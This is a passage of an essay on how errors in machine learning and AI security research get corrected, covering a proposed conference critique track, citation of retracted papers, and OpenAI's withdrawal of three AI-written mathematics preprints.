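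Correcting a benchmark poses a further problem because other people's scores depend on the benchmark. The note Gatti Pinheiro added to his CVE-Bench page is a good model because it gives the date, the fault and the effect on each score. But he can correct only his own page, and anyone who copied the old scores has to find the note themselves.

### A conference track for refutations

The big machine learning conferences have even fewer ways to correct a paper than the publishers do. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, they have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, no way to attach a correction to a paper, and no power to make authors withdraw one. ICLR, one of the three largest, allows public comments on submissions, but these get little attention and no independent expert checks them. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations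 and Critiques" Track*, a position paper from June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a track for papers that criticise published research.

Reviewers would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether the critique concerns a central claim, whether it is constructive, and how much it changes what the field believes. They would also check that the criticised authors knew about the objections and had a chance to answer. Those authors could take part in the review. Anonymous review might be impossible, since the evidence may include public exchanges between the two sides. The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, as journals do with errata. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot.

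They chose the name because a result can be reproducible while the conclusion is wrong. One of their cases is *Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. It claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. Rerunning the original experiment would not have exposed the faulty proof.

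Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote a sample submission about a paper on min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next word. ICLR had selected the paper in 2025 for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get. They re-examined the paper's evidence, ran more experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim. They stand by the analysis but ask readers to judge it as an example of what the track would publish.

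Proponents of a critique track admit that it could attract petty complaints and personal attacks disguised as science, and that coordinated campaigns could target researchers with highly cited papers. Critiques can also be wrong. One team that attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense for image classifiers, first reported that the defense was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. The proposed safeguards are strict standards, a right of reply, and, if necessary, several rounds of exchange between critics and authors.

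One objection is that the main conferences already accept good critiques. ICML, for instance, published the study by Athalye and colleagues that examined nine image defenses. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers often don't care about the criticised paper and so see little point in the critique. Both sides are partly right about AI security, where attacks on well-known defenses already get published but attacks on obscure ones seldom earn a critic much credit.

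The proposed track might do little for people who criticise obscure papers, because reviewers would weigh how influential the criticised paper is, even though a company can rely on a filter that hardly any researcher has cited. Critics would also have to wait for the next deadline and then for the reviews. The track would improve the record for later researchers, but people deciding whether to install a defense this month would still depend on preprints and blog posts.

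It is not clear whether any large conference had opened such a track by late 2026, but some narrower venues exist. A reproducibility challenge that began with ICLR 2018 has grown into a small conference, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies and gives them a certificate. In 2020 ICML and NeurIPS also hosted *Machine Learning Retrospectives*, where authors could correct their own earlier papers. Schaeffer and colleagues value these efforts but say they mostly test whether results reproduce and that fewer people see them. Even at the journal, one researcher had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers to get a critique accepted.

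### Do corrections reach the people who cite the work?

Nobody appears to have measured this for AI security. No study seems to give the share of papers that cite a broken defense without mentioning the break. There is also no published withdrawal rate for arXiv papers in the field, although the dataset from Rao and colleagues would be a starting point for calculating one.

The closest evidence covers computer science as a whole. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) found 2,816 computer science papers among the 33,955 entries in the Retraction Watch database in May 2022. For 56% of the computer science papers, the retraction notice gave little or no reason, compared with 26% in other subjects. Retracted papers continued to receive citations, with a median of three and a maximum of 18 after retraction, and about 30% had at least one citation from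 a review article. If a notice gives no reason, someone who built on the paper can't tell from it whether the part they used is affected.

Those figures don't transfer well to broken defenses. A retracted paper has a formal notice, while most broken defenses have none, which suggests that errors in them spread more easily. But researchers often cite a defense because somebody broke it, so a raw count of later citations would treat a paper that discusses the break in detail as one that accepts the original claim.

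Better-known figures come from medicine. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a finding that, in a large archive of biomedical articles, only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. There is no good reason to expect the same percentage in AI security, because it relies much more on preprints, while medicine has formal notices, long-lived journals and indexes that flag retractions.

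Corrections may spread more widely when the original paper is well known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Among papers that had been cited before retraction, the more highly cited ones lost a larger share of the citations they would otherwise have received, and their retractions attracted more attention. If the same holds in AI security, which nobody has tested, errors are most likely to persist in papers that few people discuss.

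The field's own evidence consists of individual cases. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it answers. Few people cite the critique, but some of those who don't may have read it and disagreed. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe Doc2Vec, a method of representing documents as numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

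### Three manuscripts withdrawn within a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public log kept with the manuscripts.

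An error in a proof is easier to settle than one in an experiment because the whole argument is on the page. Once someone points out the faulty line, any competent reader can check it without rerunning a model or disputing a judge's verdicts. Readers can also tell which other results are affected, since any proof that uses the broken construction fails too. The theorem may still be true, but the proof can be withdrawn before anyone settles that.

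Suppose instead that someone finds that a jailbreak paper used a lenient judge. The reported 90% success rate is then too high, but correcting it requires grading the model's answers again, if the authors kept them. Otherwise somebody has to rerun the attack on a model that the developer may have changed or retired. The authors and their critics can also defend different definitions of success.

OpenAI also controlled the collection, so it could act as soon as it accepted the error. Some claims in AI security can be refuted just as clearly. Carlini used a grey square to refute one of Sabre's results, but the conference published the paper anyway. A decisive argument changes the record only if the publisher or the authors are willing to act on it.
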